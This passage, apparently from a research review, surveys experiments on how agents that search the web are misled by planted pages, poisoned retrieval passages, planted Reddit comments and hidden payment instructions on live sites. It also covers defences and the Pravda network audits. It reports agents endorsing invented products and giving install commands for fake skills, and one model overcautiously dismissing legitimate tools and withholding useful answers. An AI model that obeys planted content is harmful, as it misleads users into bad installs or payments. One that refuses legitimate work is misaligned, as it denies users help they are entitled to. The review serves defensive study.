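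The citation chain produced partial shifts in 15.0% of its failed attacks, the forged authority in 9.6% and the three agreeing sources in 8.8%. The hidden text and the mismatched summaries had rates between 2.5% and 2.7%. Those attacks rarely worked, so their rates may be close to the ordinary variation between two runs. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its rate of partial shifts was only slightly higher, at 3.0%, so the attacks don't seem to have influenced it much.

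A separate judge that wasn't told about the attacks rated how credible each answer looked. Answers that endorsed the invented product averaged 0.39 out of 1, compared with 0.79 for the others, so an outside reviewer might notice that something was wrong. On consumer IT questions, however, the models gave their own corrupted answers an average of 0.61, while the judge gave them 0.30. An agent that reviews its own recommendation before acting may therefore miss the problem.

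### Asking for two or three independent sources

Chen and colleagues also tested a defensive prompt on three of the more vulnerable models. It instructed the agent to require two to three independent sources before accepting a claim, to rank sources by quality and to treat all web content as possibly hostile. Each arrow below goes from the success rate without the prompt to the rate with it.

| Model | All attacks | One forged authority | Three agreeing sources | Citation chain |
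|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 → 24.6% | 27.3 → 25.0% | 72.7 → 54.5% | 65.9 → 68.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 → 12.9% | 22.7 → 18.2% | 34.1 → 13.6% | 61.4 → 45.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 → 6.1% | 25.0 → 4.5% | 29.5 → 6.8% | 45.5 → 25.0% |

On all three models, the prompt reduced the success of attacks that used three planted pages, even though those pages appear to satisfy its demand for two or three sources, which could have helped the attacker. The warning about hostile content may have caused most of the reduction, but the researchers didn't test the parts of the prompt separately.

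The prompt was less useful against the citation chain, although the word "independent" should have ruled the chain out. On Gemini 3 Flash, the chain succeeded on one more question out of 44 with the prompt than without it. These models are apparently better at responding to a general warning than at working out which sources depend on others.

A warning can also make the attack more successful. In Luo and Chen's experiment, a prompt that urged scepticism raised the attack's success rate by an average of 24 percentage points on the six closed models, and by 44 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Answers that endorsed a false claim often cited community discussion that appeared in none of the altered pages, so the models had generated some of the corroboration themselves.

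The software around the model also affects how often the attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, which they adapted for their test. The forged authority's success rate rose from 27.3% to 59.1% on Gemini 3 Flash but fell from 22.7% to 11.4% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers didn't establish which part of OpenClaw caused these changes.

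### When the recommendation is an install command

A bad recommendation is more dangerous if the agent can act on it. Chen and colleagues tested this with skills, which are add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. The user asked which skill to install for a task such as handling payroll or managing cloud servers, and three planted sources recommended one that didn't exist.

Across three families of agent software, GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted it in 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in none. In a related set of ten OpenClaw tasks, GPT-5.4-mini gave the exact installation command every time, though it had endorsed only 0.8% of the planted claims in the main experiment. It may have resisted those claims by relying on what it already knew, which would have been little help with new software.

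These failures don't depend on agreement between sources. In smaller OpenClaw tests, with four tasks for each kind of attack, GPT-5.4-mini also accepted the invented skill every time when the attacker had planted only one source.

Claude had a perfect score, but it never gave a useful answer on the ten OpenClaw tasks with no planted pages, and in eight it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten properly. In four of the tasks, the researchers replaced the request with a harmless one that only required reading information, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude then stopped dismissing OpenClaw, but it still withheld a useful answer in three of the four. It did not wrongly dismiss the software in three clean tests with another agent, Hermes, so it doesn't reject every unfamiliar tool.

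### When only one page is planted

Further searching counters a misleading page better when the attacker has planted only one. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in up to three agent designs on 300 cases. They added one unreliable page to the results of the agent's first search and left the results of later searches unaltered. The cases covered misinformation, planted instructions, advertising, biased content and harmful advice.

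Attack success rates ranged from 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, when the software searched once and gave the model the results, to 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the model could search up to three times. The rates are high partly because Dong and colleagues kept only cases that had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. Without the planted page, agents gave the unsafe answer in 0.8% of cases on average.

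Misinformation was the most successful category. With a single search, GPT-5 followed planted instructions in 5.0% of cases but repeated planted misinformation in 35.6%. As in SearchGEO, the page's position made little difference. The success rate on GPT-4.1-mini was 94.6% with the page first and 90.5% with it last.

Allowing GPT-4.1-mini more searches didn't help, because it usually stopped early. Its failure rate stayed near 74% whether the limit was three searches or nine. When the researchers forced it to use all its searches, the rate fell to 49.9% with three and 36.7% with nine, as it retrieved more honest pages. A coordinated attacker could reduce this benefit by also planting pages for the follow-up searches.

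A reminder that websites may be unreliable had little effect. First asking GPT-4.1-mini to filter the results roughly halved the attack's success rate, although the filter caught only 44.2% of the planted pages. The model could recognise some bad sources when filtering was its only task, but it often used them anyway when it was answering a question.

GPT-5-mini did better, possibly because it reflected on its search results. The attack succeeded in 123 of the 664 cases where a summary of the model's reasoning showed such reflection, and in 151 of the 178 where the summary didn't. This is only a correlation, and the summaries may leave out much of the reasoning.

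### How far the SearchGEO results generalise

SearchGEO's rates apply only once the planted pages are in the search results. The researchers put them there, but a real attacker would have to get them to rank well, which is harder with three pages than with one. Using three sources would therefore give an attacker a smaller overall advantage than it did in the experiment. The experiment also used saved results rather than the live web. About 30% of the honest results contained only a short summary because of paywalls and blocks on automated reading, so the agent had less honest evidence to weigh against the planted pages.

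GPT-5.4-mini wrote the first drafts of the planted texts, judged the answers and was one of the models tested. Chen and colleagues checked for bias in two ways. Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample of the same answers and agreed with GPT-5.4-mini every time. Claude also rewrote some of the planted texts, which changed the result in at most one of 308 cases. But both checks used GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, and attacks had succeeded against it only twice in the main experiment, so the checks provide little evidence about how the judge or the texts might have affected results on the weaker models.

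The models' ranking also varies between tests. In Luo and Chen's test with the top three pages altered, Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant of the 12 models, with a fooled rate of 13.3%, compared with 49.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude may have resisted SearchGEO by detecting suspicious promotion, and a real review with only the brand changed contains little of that to detect. Luo and Chen's models also couldn't run another search.

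Models' prior knowledge seems to explain some of the variation between topics. Luo and Chen's invented brands succeeded 22.8% of the time for phones and computers, where models know the real brands well, and 81.7% of the time for restaurants. A small supplier's bank details are closer to the restaurant case, because models are unlikely to know them already.

### Results on newer models

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They mixed 770 planted pages about invented brands with 72,039 real ones and let the agents search and open pages for up to ten rounds. The number of planted pages stayed the same, but their content changed across three levels. At the first level, the pages only asserted the claim. At the second, they placed it in something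 like a buying guide or review. At the third, they added apparent corroboration, such as ratings, certifications and user feedback.

The table shows how often agents that had seen a planted brand endorsed it. The arrows show the effect of a prompt that warned about false evidence.

| Model | Bare claim | Natural context | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 → 17.2% | 38.6 → 19.6% | 51.6 → 33.3% |
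| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 → 33.3% | 47.6 → 49.2% | 46.8 → 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 → 10.9% | 32.3 → 24.2% | 35.9 → 18.8% |
| Average of all ten | 43 → 29% | 48 → 36% | 51 → 39% |

Without a warning, eight of the ten models endorsed the false claim more often when it appeared to be corroborated than when it was merely asserted. The number of pages was constant, so the increase can't come from extra chances to mislead the agent or from crowding out other pages. However, the third-level pages also looked more official, so this isn't a pure test of agreement. The average increase was eight percentage points, much smaller than the increase from one source to three on Gemini 3 Flash.

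Newer models can still be misled. Opus 4.8 endorsed the invented brand in about half of the cases with apparent corroboration, whereas the earlier Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed one in SearchGEO. This difference is probably due more to the tests than to the models. Bi and colleagues asked for product recommendations, where a planted brand is easy to add to a list, and they counted even weak endorsements such as "worth considering". They didn't test Opus 5, which later did well against planted instructions.

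In this experiment, turning on extended reasoning lowered the rate without a warning from 47.8% to 38.1% on Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% on Qwen3.8-27B. But Luo and Chen found that reasoning raised the fooled rate on two smaller models, by 18 and 9 points. Their models could reason only about the pages they had been given, while Bi and colleagues' models could use reasoning to decide what to look up next.

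The warning also made agents more likely to search for independent evidence about the planted brand and open a new, honest page. They did so in about 17% of cases at all three levels, compared with about 2% without the warning. Even so, agents endorsed the claim more often when the planted pages appeared to corroborate it. Only 23 of the warned runs accepted a planted brand at first and then found independent evidence, so it's hard to say how often such a check leads an agent to reverse its decision.

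## Can planted documents mislead an agent that reads many sources?

Planted documents can mislead an agent that reads many sources, even when most of those sources are genuine. In experiments, genuine documents that contradicted the planted claim protected agents well. They helped much less when they didn't address the claim, or when the planted documents changed what the agent looked up next.

### Six planted passages among ten

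Much of the early work on this question used RAG systems, which answer from retrieved passages. In the best-known attack, PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each question in the collection the system searched. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, report a success rate of more than 90% for this attack with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023.

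Lee and Kim's benchmark tests how a model answers when it receives planted and genuine passages together. It has 2,982 questions, each with six planted passages that support the same wrong answer. In the controlled test, a model answers from ten passages: the six planted ones, two that support the correct answer and two others.

Lee and Kim compared planted sets of near-identical copies with planted sets that expressed the claim in varied wording. They used a subset of 500 questions and one model, Qwen2.5-72B.

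| Planted passages | Correct answer | Attacker's answer | No answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Varied wording | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

Planted texts with varied wording produced the attacker's answer almost six times as often as identical copies. This fits the SearchGEO results but is ambiguous in the same way, because six different texts also give an attacker more chances to succeed than six copies do.

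The copies still reduced the model's accuracy sharply, even more than the varied passages did, mostly because the model gave no answer or some other wrong one. Some of those other wrong answers may be successful attacks that the benchmark miscounted because it had recorded the wrong target. Lee and Kim had to change the recorded target in about a third of the sets in an earlier pool because the passages mostly supported a different answer. If any such errors remained among the copies, the true gap in attack success between copies and varied wording would be smaller.

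Lee and Kim then tried to detect the planted sets with two filters. The first measures word overlap, the number of distinct words two passages share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. With a threshold of 0.60, it caught all the copied sets and none of the varied ones, whose average overlap was 0.27.

The second filter compares the passages' embeddings, or numerical representations. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, it caught 85.8% of the varied sets and flagged 1.8% of pairs of honest passages on the same topic. At 0.90, it caught 98.6% of the varied sets but flagged 12.1% of the honest pairs. At 0.99, it caught 2.0% of the varied sets.

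The embedding filter therefore works fairly well, but false alarms would be more common in use than the 1.8% rate suggests, because that rate applies to each pair of passages. Ten honest passages on one topic form 45 pairs. If false alarms were independent, about 56% of such groups would produce at least one.

### Wrong answers that the attacker didn't choose

The attack success rate counts only the attacker's answer, so it misses cases where planted passages cause a model to fail in some other way. Lee and Kim emphasise that models gave no answer, or a wrong answer other than the attacker's, 47% to 66% of the time when a normal search fetched the passages, including planted ones. But the same models did so 52% to 71% of the time with nothing planted, so the attack can't have caused most of these failures. Some were due to strict scoring, which required an answer to match an accepted form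 exactly. A looser rule raised accuracy by 4.6 to 13.4 percentage points.

A better measure uses only the questions each model answered correctly without planted passages. The table shows what happened to those answers when six of the ten passages were planted.

| Model | Still correct | Attacker's answer | No answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.4% | 26.2% | 31.4% | 12.0% |
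| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.5% | 21.0% | 46.4% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.1% | 26.6% | 17.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 26.9% | 39.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7% | 22.0% | 41.0% | 15.3% |

The models lost between 70% and 78% of their correct answers, but only 21% to 27% changed to the attacker's answer. An attacker who only wants to stop an agent from answering correctly therefore succeeds much more often than the attack success rate suggests.

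Giving no answer is usually safer for the user than giving a wrong one. If the accounts assistant asks a colleague which bank details are right, the company loses a little time, but if it pays the wrong account, the company may lose the money, even if the attacker doesn't own that account. A defence that makes the agent abstain instead of giving the attacker's answer is therefore better than one that makes it give a different wrong answer, although both lower the attack success rate equally.

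Over the whole benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer 21.2% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B did so 21.0% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B gave other wrong answers more often, at 41.0% compared with 23.8%. Unfinished answers may explain most of this difference, because GPT-OSS-120B ran out of space on 14% to 23% of its answers and the scoring counted these as other wrong answers.

When a normal search chose the ten passages, an average of about four of the six planted ones reached the model. Models then gave the attacker's answer 15% to 22% of the time. Including all six barely changed that range (16% to 22%) but lowered the share of correct answers from 19–35% to 12–19%.

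All five models are old (four date from 2024), so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. The models also could not run another search, which an agent can do if it doubts the first ten passages.

### Planted documents can redirect the research

A deep research agent answers an open question with a long report. It divides the question into subquestions, searches for answers to each one, reads the results and uses what it learns to write more subquestions. A planted document that it reads early can therefore affect what it searches for later.

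In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted documents could mislead gpt-researcher, an open-source agent, running on OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. They wrote 25 questions, ranging from controversial issues to trend forecasts. For each question, up to five planted documents supported a false or slanted account and competed with real web pages for places in the search results.

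A long report can adopt part of a false account without adopting all of it, so Pan and colleagues measured how much of each report the planted documents had affected. They took 30 claims from the report, and another model judged whether each one matched a claim in the planted documents. The claims have different weights, from 4 for a plain fact to 8 for a claim that frames the whole topic. The score, called PRISM, is

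(total weight of the matching claims) / (total weight of all the claims).

Suppose a report has 20 factual claims and 10 framing claims, and five of the framing claims match. Only 17% of the claims match, but the score is 40/160, or 25%.

With five planted documents, the average score was 26.4% over all 25 questions and 38.5% over a subset of ten that Pan and colleagues used to compare attacks and defences. These scores measure how much of a report matched the false account, not how often the attack worked. They depend on weights chosen by judgement and, to some extent, on the judging model. Seven judges gave average scores between 23.8% and 28.2% for one set of ten reports.

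The comparison of attacks gives evidence that mutual support matters. Varied documents that only asserted their claims scored 20.6%. The score rose to 27.9% when the documents also argued for their claims, and to 38.5% when they built on one another as well. An adapted version of PoisonedRAG scored 23.0%. Each attack used five documents, so the increases can't come from extra documents. But the linked documents might also have been easier for the agent's searches to find, and ten questions is a small sample.

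Pan and colleagues then separated the effect of the research plan from the effect of the documents. They saved the lists of subquestions from runs with one planted document and from runs with five. They then reused each list with either one or five planted documents available to the later searches.

| Where the subquestions came from | Score with one planted document | Score with five planted documents |
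|---|---|---|
| A run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| A run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first list, four extra documents made no difference, probably because few subquestions led to them. The second list raised the score even when only one planted document was available. Most of the harm therefore came from what the agent decided to investigate, and the extra documents mattered only when it asked questions they answered.

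Deeper research didn't reduce the influence of the planted documents. With three planted documents, scores stayed between 13% and 16% as Pan and colleagues added levels of subquestions. The deeper reports were more likely to state planted claims as facts and less likely to present them as interpretations, which may make the claims harder for a reader to notice.

### Keeping the original question in view

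Pan and colleagues' defence, Root Query Anchoring, repeats the user's original question in the prompt whenever the agent writes new subquestions or extracts findings from what it reads. It lowered the score on the ten questions from 38.5% to 18.3%. An automatic measure of report quality also rose from 0.50 to 0.62, which the team attributes to the reports staying closer to the topic.

The defence also lowered the scores of two other agents, from 7.5% to 4.0% on Perplexica and from 15.9% to 6.6% on DeerFlow. Scores varied so much between questions that ten questions are too few to measure these benefits precisely. The defence also leaves the planted documents among the evidence, so it can't help much if those documents directly address the original question.

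*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Luo and Chen) tested a stricter version of the defence, which discarded any follow-up search whose meaning was too far from the original question. In the experiment, the attacker invented a criterion for comparing products, such as a new laboratory measurement, and planted pages on which a mediocre product scored well. The defence reduced the share of runs in which the agent searched for the invented criterion from 75.6% to 54.4%, but the agent still chose the attacker's product 20.0% of the time, the same rate as without the defence.

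Comparing follow-up searches with the original question, and discarding those too far from it in meaning, can catch an agent that wanders off the subject. Searches for the false criterion for judging power stations often passed because they were still on the subject. The agent also often found the planted pages in its first round of searching, before there were any follow-up searches to discard.

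### One comment on a popular page

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies an attacker who adds text to a page that agents already read, such as a Reddit thread. Such an attacker may not need to get a new page to rank well in search results.

In a test of how predictably agents choose what to read, three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, used GPT-4o-mini to research 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses they retrieved were on sites where users write the content, and the same pages often appeared for related questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube page for 11 different questions about comparing products. An attacker could therefore choose a useful page to plant text on without knowing what a user would ask.

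Zhang and colleagues avoided altering real websites by inserting the planted text into search results before the agents received them. In the main test, they added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the short summary of one page in the results. The planted text reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, and the final report named the invented item in 22% to 37% of runs. The abstract's figure of 38% to 51% covers only the runs in which the planted text reached the agent.

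They also tested planted text on three pages, then repeated the test with entire Reddit threads instead of short summaries. The table shows how often the final report named the invented item.

| Agent | One summary | Three summaries | Three full threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 30.7% | 40.9% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 37.1% | 45.8% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 21.7% | 32.8% | 18.3% |

Planting text on three pages helped the attacker in two ways. The agent was more likely to receive at least one of the texts, and agents that received any planted text were somewhat more likely to name the item. The second effect might come from agreement between the pages or just from extra mentions of the item.

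In the full threads, planted text typically made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, yet they named the invented item in 30% to 53% of the runs where the planted text reached them. This is partly because the agents didn't check individual comments and treated all the text on a page as usable evidence once they had chosen it.

Naming an item is a much weaker result than ranking it first. In one example, a report on Mexican restaurants in Austin began with a well-known real restaurant and listed the invented one further down as "highly recommended". How often agents named an invented item also varied by subject. In runs that received the text from one planted summary, agents named an invented alternative to a roadside assistance club 45% to 100% of the time, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency only 0% to 30% of the time.

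### Why the finished reports look normal

A poisoned report may be hard to recognise by its style or content. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully poisoned report with the one the same agent wrote on the same question without planted text. These pairs averaged between 0.86 and 0.89 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, while pairs of clean reports on the same general topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80.

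The second group is a weak baseline because its reports answered different questions. Two clean reports on the same question might be more alike than a clean report and a poisoned one. Even so, a general check for unusual reports would probably miss the attack, which changes only a sentence or two. A defender also wouldn't normally have a clean report to compare with.

Blocking every site with user-written content stops this attack. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, its average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They think the score doesn't reflect the value of first-hand experience and informal advice, which is plausible for a question about cancelling a broadband contract. Blocking these sites also doesn't stop text planted elsewhere.

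The commercial agents are harder to assess. User-written pages supplied 12.1% of the sources that Google's Gemini Deep Research cited on the same questions, but only 0.4% of those cited by OpenAI's Deep Research. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack either product because that would have meant putting false text on the live web. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks on, and defences for, agents that search the web, and none had tested planted content on a commercial deep research product from the first search to the final report.

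### Does reading more sources help?

Reading more sources often helps, especially when the attacker has planted only a few and can't control what the agent reads next. The SafeSearch tests showed this with one planted page, and Pan and colleagues found something similar with several planted documents. Making the agent retrieve 20 documents per search lowered the FORGE score from 38.5% to 23.9%.

Bi and colleagues tested this with two newer models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, in two setups. The model either received the contents of the top pages from a single search or could keep searching and opening pages. Both models endorsed invented brands less often when they could keep searching, with or without a warning about false evidence. This held even for questions where the model had seen the planted brand in both setups, so avoiding the planted pages doesn't fully explain the difference.

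However, the models got little better at recognising that the planted evidence was unreliable. They may have rejected the invented brand mainly because further searching turned up better-known products to recommend. Across all ten models, the average score for recognising bad evidence fell from 1.02 to 0.33 out of 2 when the planted pages appeared to corroborate the claim instead of just stating it. An agent that rejects a false claim without seeing why it is false may accept the next one if there are fewer good alternatives.

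The experiment by Luo and colleagues shows the limits of honest evidence most clearly. They invented five products in each of 20 categories and wrote either 18 or six honest web pages per category. The attacker planted three pages in either case. One product was clearly best, but the attacker wanted the agent to choose the third-best. The agent searched in three rounds. The table shows how often three current models, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, chose the attacker's product.

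| Content of the three planted pages | With 18 honest pages | With 6 honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct praise for the product | 0% | 6% |
| Direct praise and an instruction to AI systems | 5% | 1% |
| An invented criterion on which the product does well | 16% | 28% |

The agents read the direct praise in every run and almost always cited it, but they sided with the honest pages that contradicted it. The invented criterion avoided contradiction because no honest page mentioned it. The planted pages were therefore the only evidence on the question the attacker wanted to be decisive, however many honest pages covered everything else.

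With six honest pages, the invented criterion made Qwen choose the attacker's product 47.5% of the time, Kimi 30.0% and DeepSeek 7.5%. DeepSeek mentioned the criterion in every report but rarely based its choice on it. Recognising an advertisement and judging whether a criterion deserves any weight may be separate skills.

More searching may even have helped the attacker here. With 18 honest pages, Qwen and DeepSeek chose the attacker's product in 12.5% of runs when they had three rounds of searching and 6.2% when they had one. The difference is only five runs out of 80, so it could be chance. But the agents searched for the invented criterion in later rounds, as the attacker had intended.

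The tests used small artificial collections and a simple search engine, and the models had extended reasoning switched off, so the rates aren't estimates for real products. Comparing the attacks is more informative, because each used three planted pages alongside the same honest pages.

### When honest documents don't contradict the claim

The same distinction may explain why Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov's tiny additions worked so often. Honest pages about restaurants in Austin don't contradict a claim that an invented restaurant is good, because their writers have never heard of it. In Luo and colleagues' test, the honest pages discussed the attacker's product and showed that others were better. The number of honest sources matters less than how many of them address the claim the answer depends on.

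An attacker can also plant documents that never state the false claim. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted passages that each gave one step of an argument, so that the model drew the false conclusion itself when it combined them. The success rate stayed high even when honest passages outnumbered the planted ones four to one. Larger models were more vulnerable, probably because they are better at connecting separate statements. The attack also used text designed to make the planted passages seem more authoritative, so splitting up the argument was not the only reason it succeeded.

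Each planted passage supplies only one piece of the deception, as in the Compositional Fragment Traps that Franklin and colleagues describe, so an agent that checked each document for internal contradictions would find nothing wrong.

Luo and colleagues describe a study called *Breadcrumbing*, in which a single planted page often had less effect on agents that checked other sources. The attack became much more successful when the attacker could add one matching entry to the results of every search. The agent then found new support for the claim each time it checked. Luo and colleagues conclude that, for agents that search repeatedly, the number of planted entries in each round measures an attacker's power better than the total number. Adding an entry to every search requires much more access than publishing a few web pages, such as control of a search tool.

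Fifty honest web pages about the supplier would do little to help the accounts assistant spot a false account number, because companies rarely publish their bank details.

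## Has coordinated deception been seen outside experiments?

Investigators have found live websites with planted instructions and networks of sites that publish the same misleading content. But as of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented public case of an agent taking a harmful action because several planted sources agreed.

### Instructions planted on live websites

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The sample contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and reviewed the matches, because many came from tutorials and articles about the problem.

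The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 Common Crawl pages, or about one page in 124,000. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387. Only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common injections are, because the researchers queried the other two services directly for injection phrases.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
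| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Some injections have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total. Most are vandalism or self-defence, and the most common wording is a request for random numbers. Site operators were responsible for about 81% of the Common Crawl cases, and visitors' comments and similar contributions made up 1.8%. Attacks like the planted Reddit comments in the last section are therefore a small part of what the search found.

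One host had 541 injections with instructions for models to treat its pages as the authority on a subject and to trust no other source. Such instructions could prevent corroboration, but they don't fake it. Another injection, an instruction to repeat a fixed string, appeared with the same wording on 1,018 hosts. This suggests a common operator or piece of software, but the injection supported no claim. Khodayari and colleagues state that their data doesn't show coordination, although 54 templates account for 95% of the injections.

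They also tested whether the injections work. Thirteen models summarised pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8.0%, for small models reading plain text, probably because plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. Some of the low rates in other formats are misleading, since 20.3% of runs with full HTML ended in an error because the page was too long for the model. The models were also only asked to write summaries, so the test can't show whether an agent with a payment tool would have paid.

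Google published its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026. It used known phrases to find candidate pages, its Gemini model to judge their intent, and people to check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, warnings to keep AI systems away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete a user's files. Most looked like experiments by individual site owners and did not use the more advanced methods that researchers had already published. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the increase could have started from a very small number.

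These searches miss false claims that contain no instruction, although such claims worked much better than hidden commands in the controlled tests of search agents. A site can also show a clean page to an archive and a different one to an AI agent. *Fooling AI Agents*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, reports disguised and changing injections on live sites, which a search for fixed phrases could easily miss. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media.

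### Websites that asked agents for money

Two sets of sites reported in July 2026 had a more obvious criminal purpose. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that poses as documentation for a programming library. It contains instructions, hidden from human visitors, for an agent to buy a $3 licence by card or in cryptocurrency.

The attacker's GitHub account has ten code repositories that link to similar sites. A programming agent could therefore find a repository and a website that appear to support each other but come from the same attacker. Of the reported injections, this is the closest to coordinated deception. Zscaler did not report whether the repositories made agents more willing to pay.

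Zscaler tested the payment trick on an agent with imaginary money and no spending limit. Four of the 26 models tested paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No agent outside this test is known to have paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site requested, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right size could have come from a person, because the site shows people the same payment options.

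A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which addresses they could trust. None trusted the fake when they could also read the official site. Only GPT-5.4 trusted it when the models had other web pages but not the official site, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when they had just the fake. One failure in each of those two conditions is very little evidence, but the results fit the experiment with the staff directory, where one authoritative source protected the models more than any warning did.

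*Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the findings to Zscaler. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, adds that the sites caused financial losses, which Zscaler doesn't document. The OECD states that such entries don't represent its official views. Counting the three accounts as separate confirmation of a theft would be the same mistake the accounts assistant made.

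### Millions of articles from a few sources

The best-documented case of consistent content across many sites is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news websites. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15,046,455 articles published between June 2023 and 28 October 2026, on 88 sites in 47 languages. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, and official websites, so a claim may appear on dozens of sites but come from a single original source.

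VIGINUM, a French government agency, linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea that the EU sanctioned in July 2025. The network still publishes about 18,000 articles a day. CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to its sites in Wikipedia, and another research group, the DFRLab, found about 40,000 of its English-language articles in Common Crawl, which AI developers use for training. These figures show that models can encounter the material, but they don't measure whether it changes the models' answers.

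The dispute about its effect began in March 2025 with an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The test used 15 false stories, according to The Decoder. Sadeghi and Blachez argue that the network writes for chatbots more than for people, a practice known as LLM grooming. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites, which supports this argument. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) notes that the American Sunlight Project had raised the same concern a month earlier.

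### Did the network cause the false answers?

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They attribute the problem to data voids, which are topics with so little reliable coverage that a chatbot has to use whatever it can find. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions or scoring rules, for using obscure questions, and for counting some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim.

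In their own test in April 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions. Three were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and ten were about narrow ones. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four used a Pravda link to support the false claim. No answer to the three questions on well-known claims cited a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues would have expected citations across all types of question if the network had changed what chatbots accept in general.

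The results for individual chatbots are also evidence against a simple explanation based on infection. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited a Pravda site, while Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations and gave false answers much less often. Citing the network and giving false answers were therefore mostly separate behaviours. Gemini could still have picked up the claims in training or from other sites, which a count of citations wouldn't show.

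Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary and don't rule out campaigns that target particular voids. They doubt that Pravda does this, because it translates material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. But a network that republishes in bulk will also fill many voids without targeting them. A Lawfare article argues that repetition across fringe outlets helps a false story exploit a void. Both explanations can be true, and together they resemble the controlled tests in which planted pages succeeded when no honest page contradicted them.

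Later audits support the view that missing coverage matters. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index built its questions from topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) summarises a study in which the think tank Demos examined claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation.

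| Audit | What the questions covered | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 10 | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
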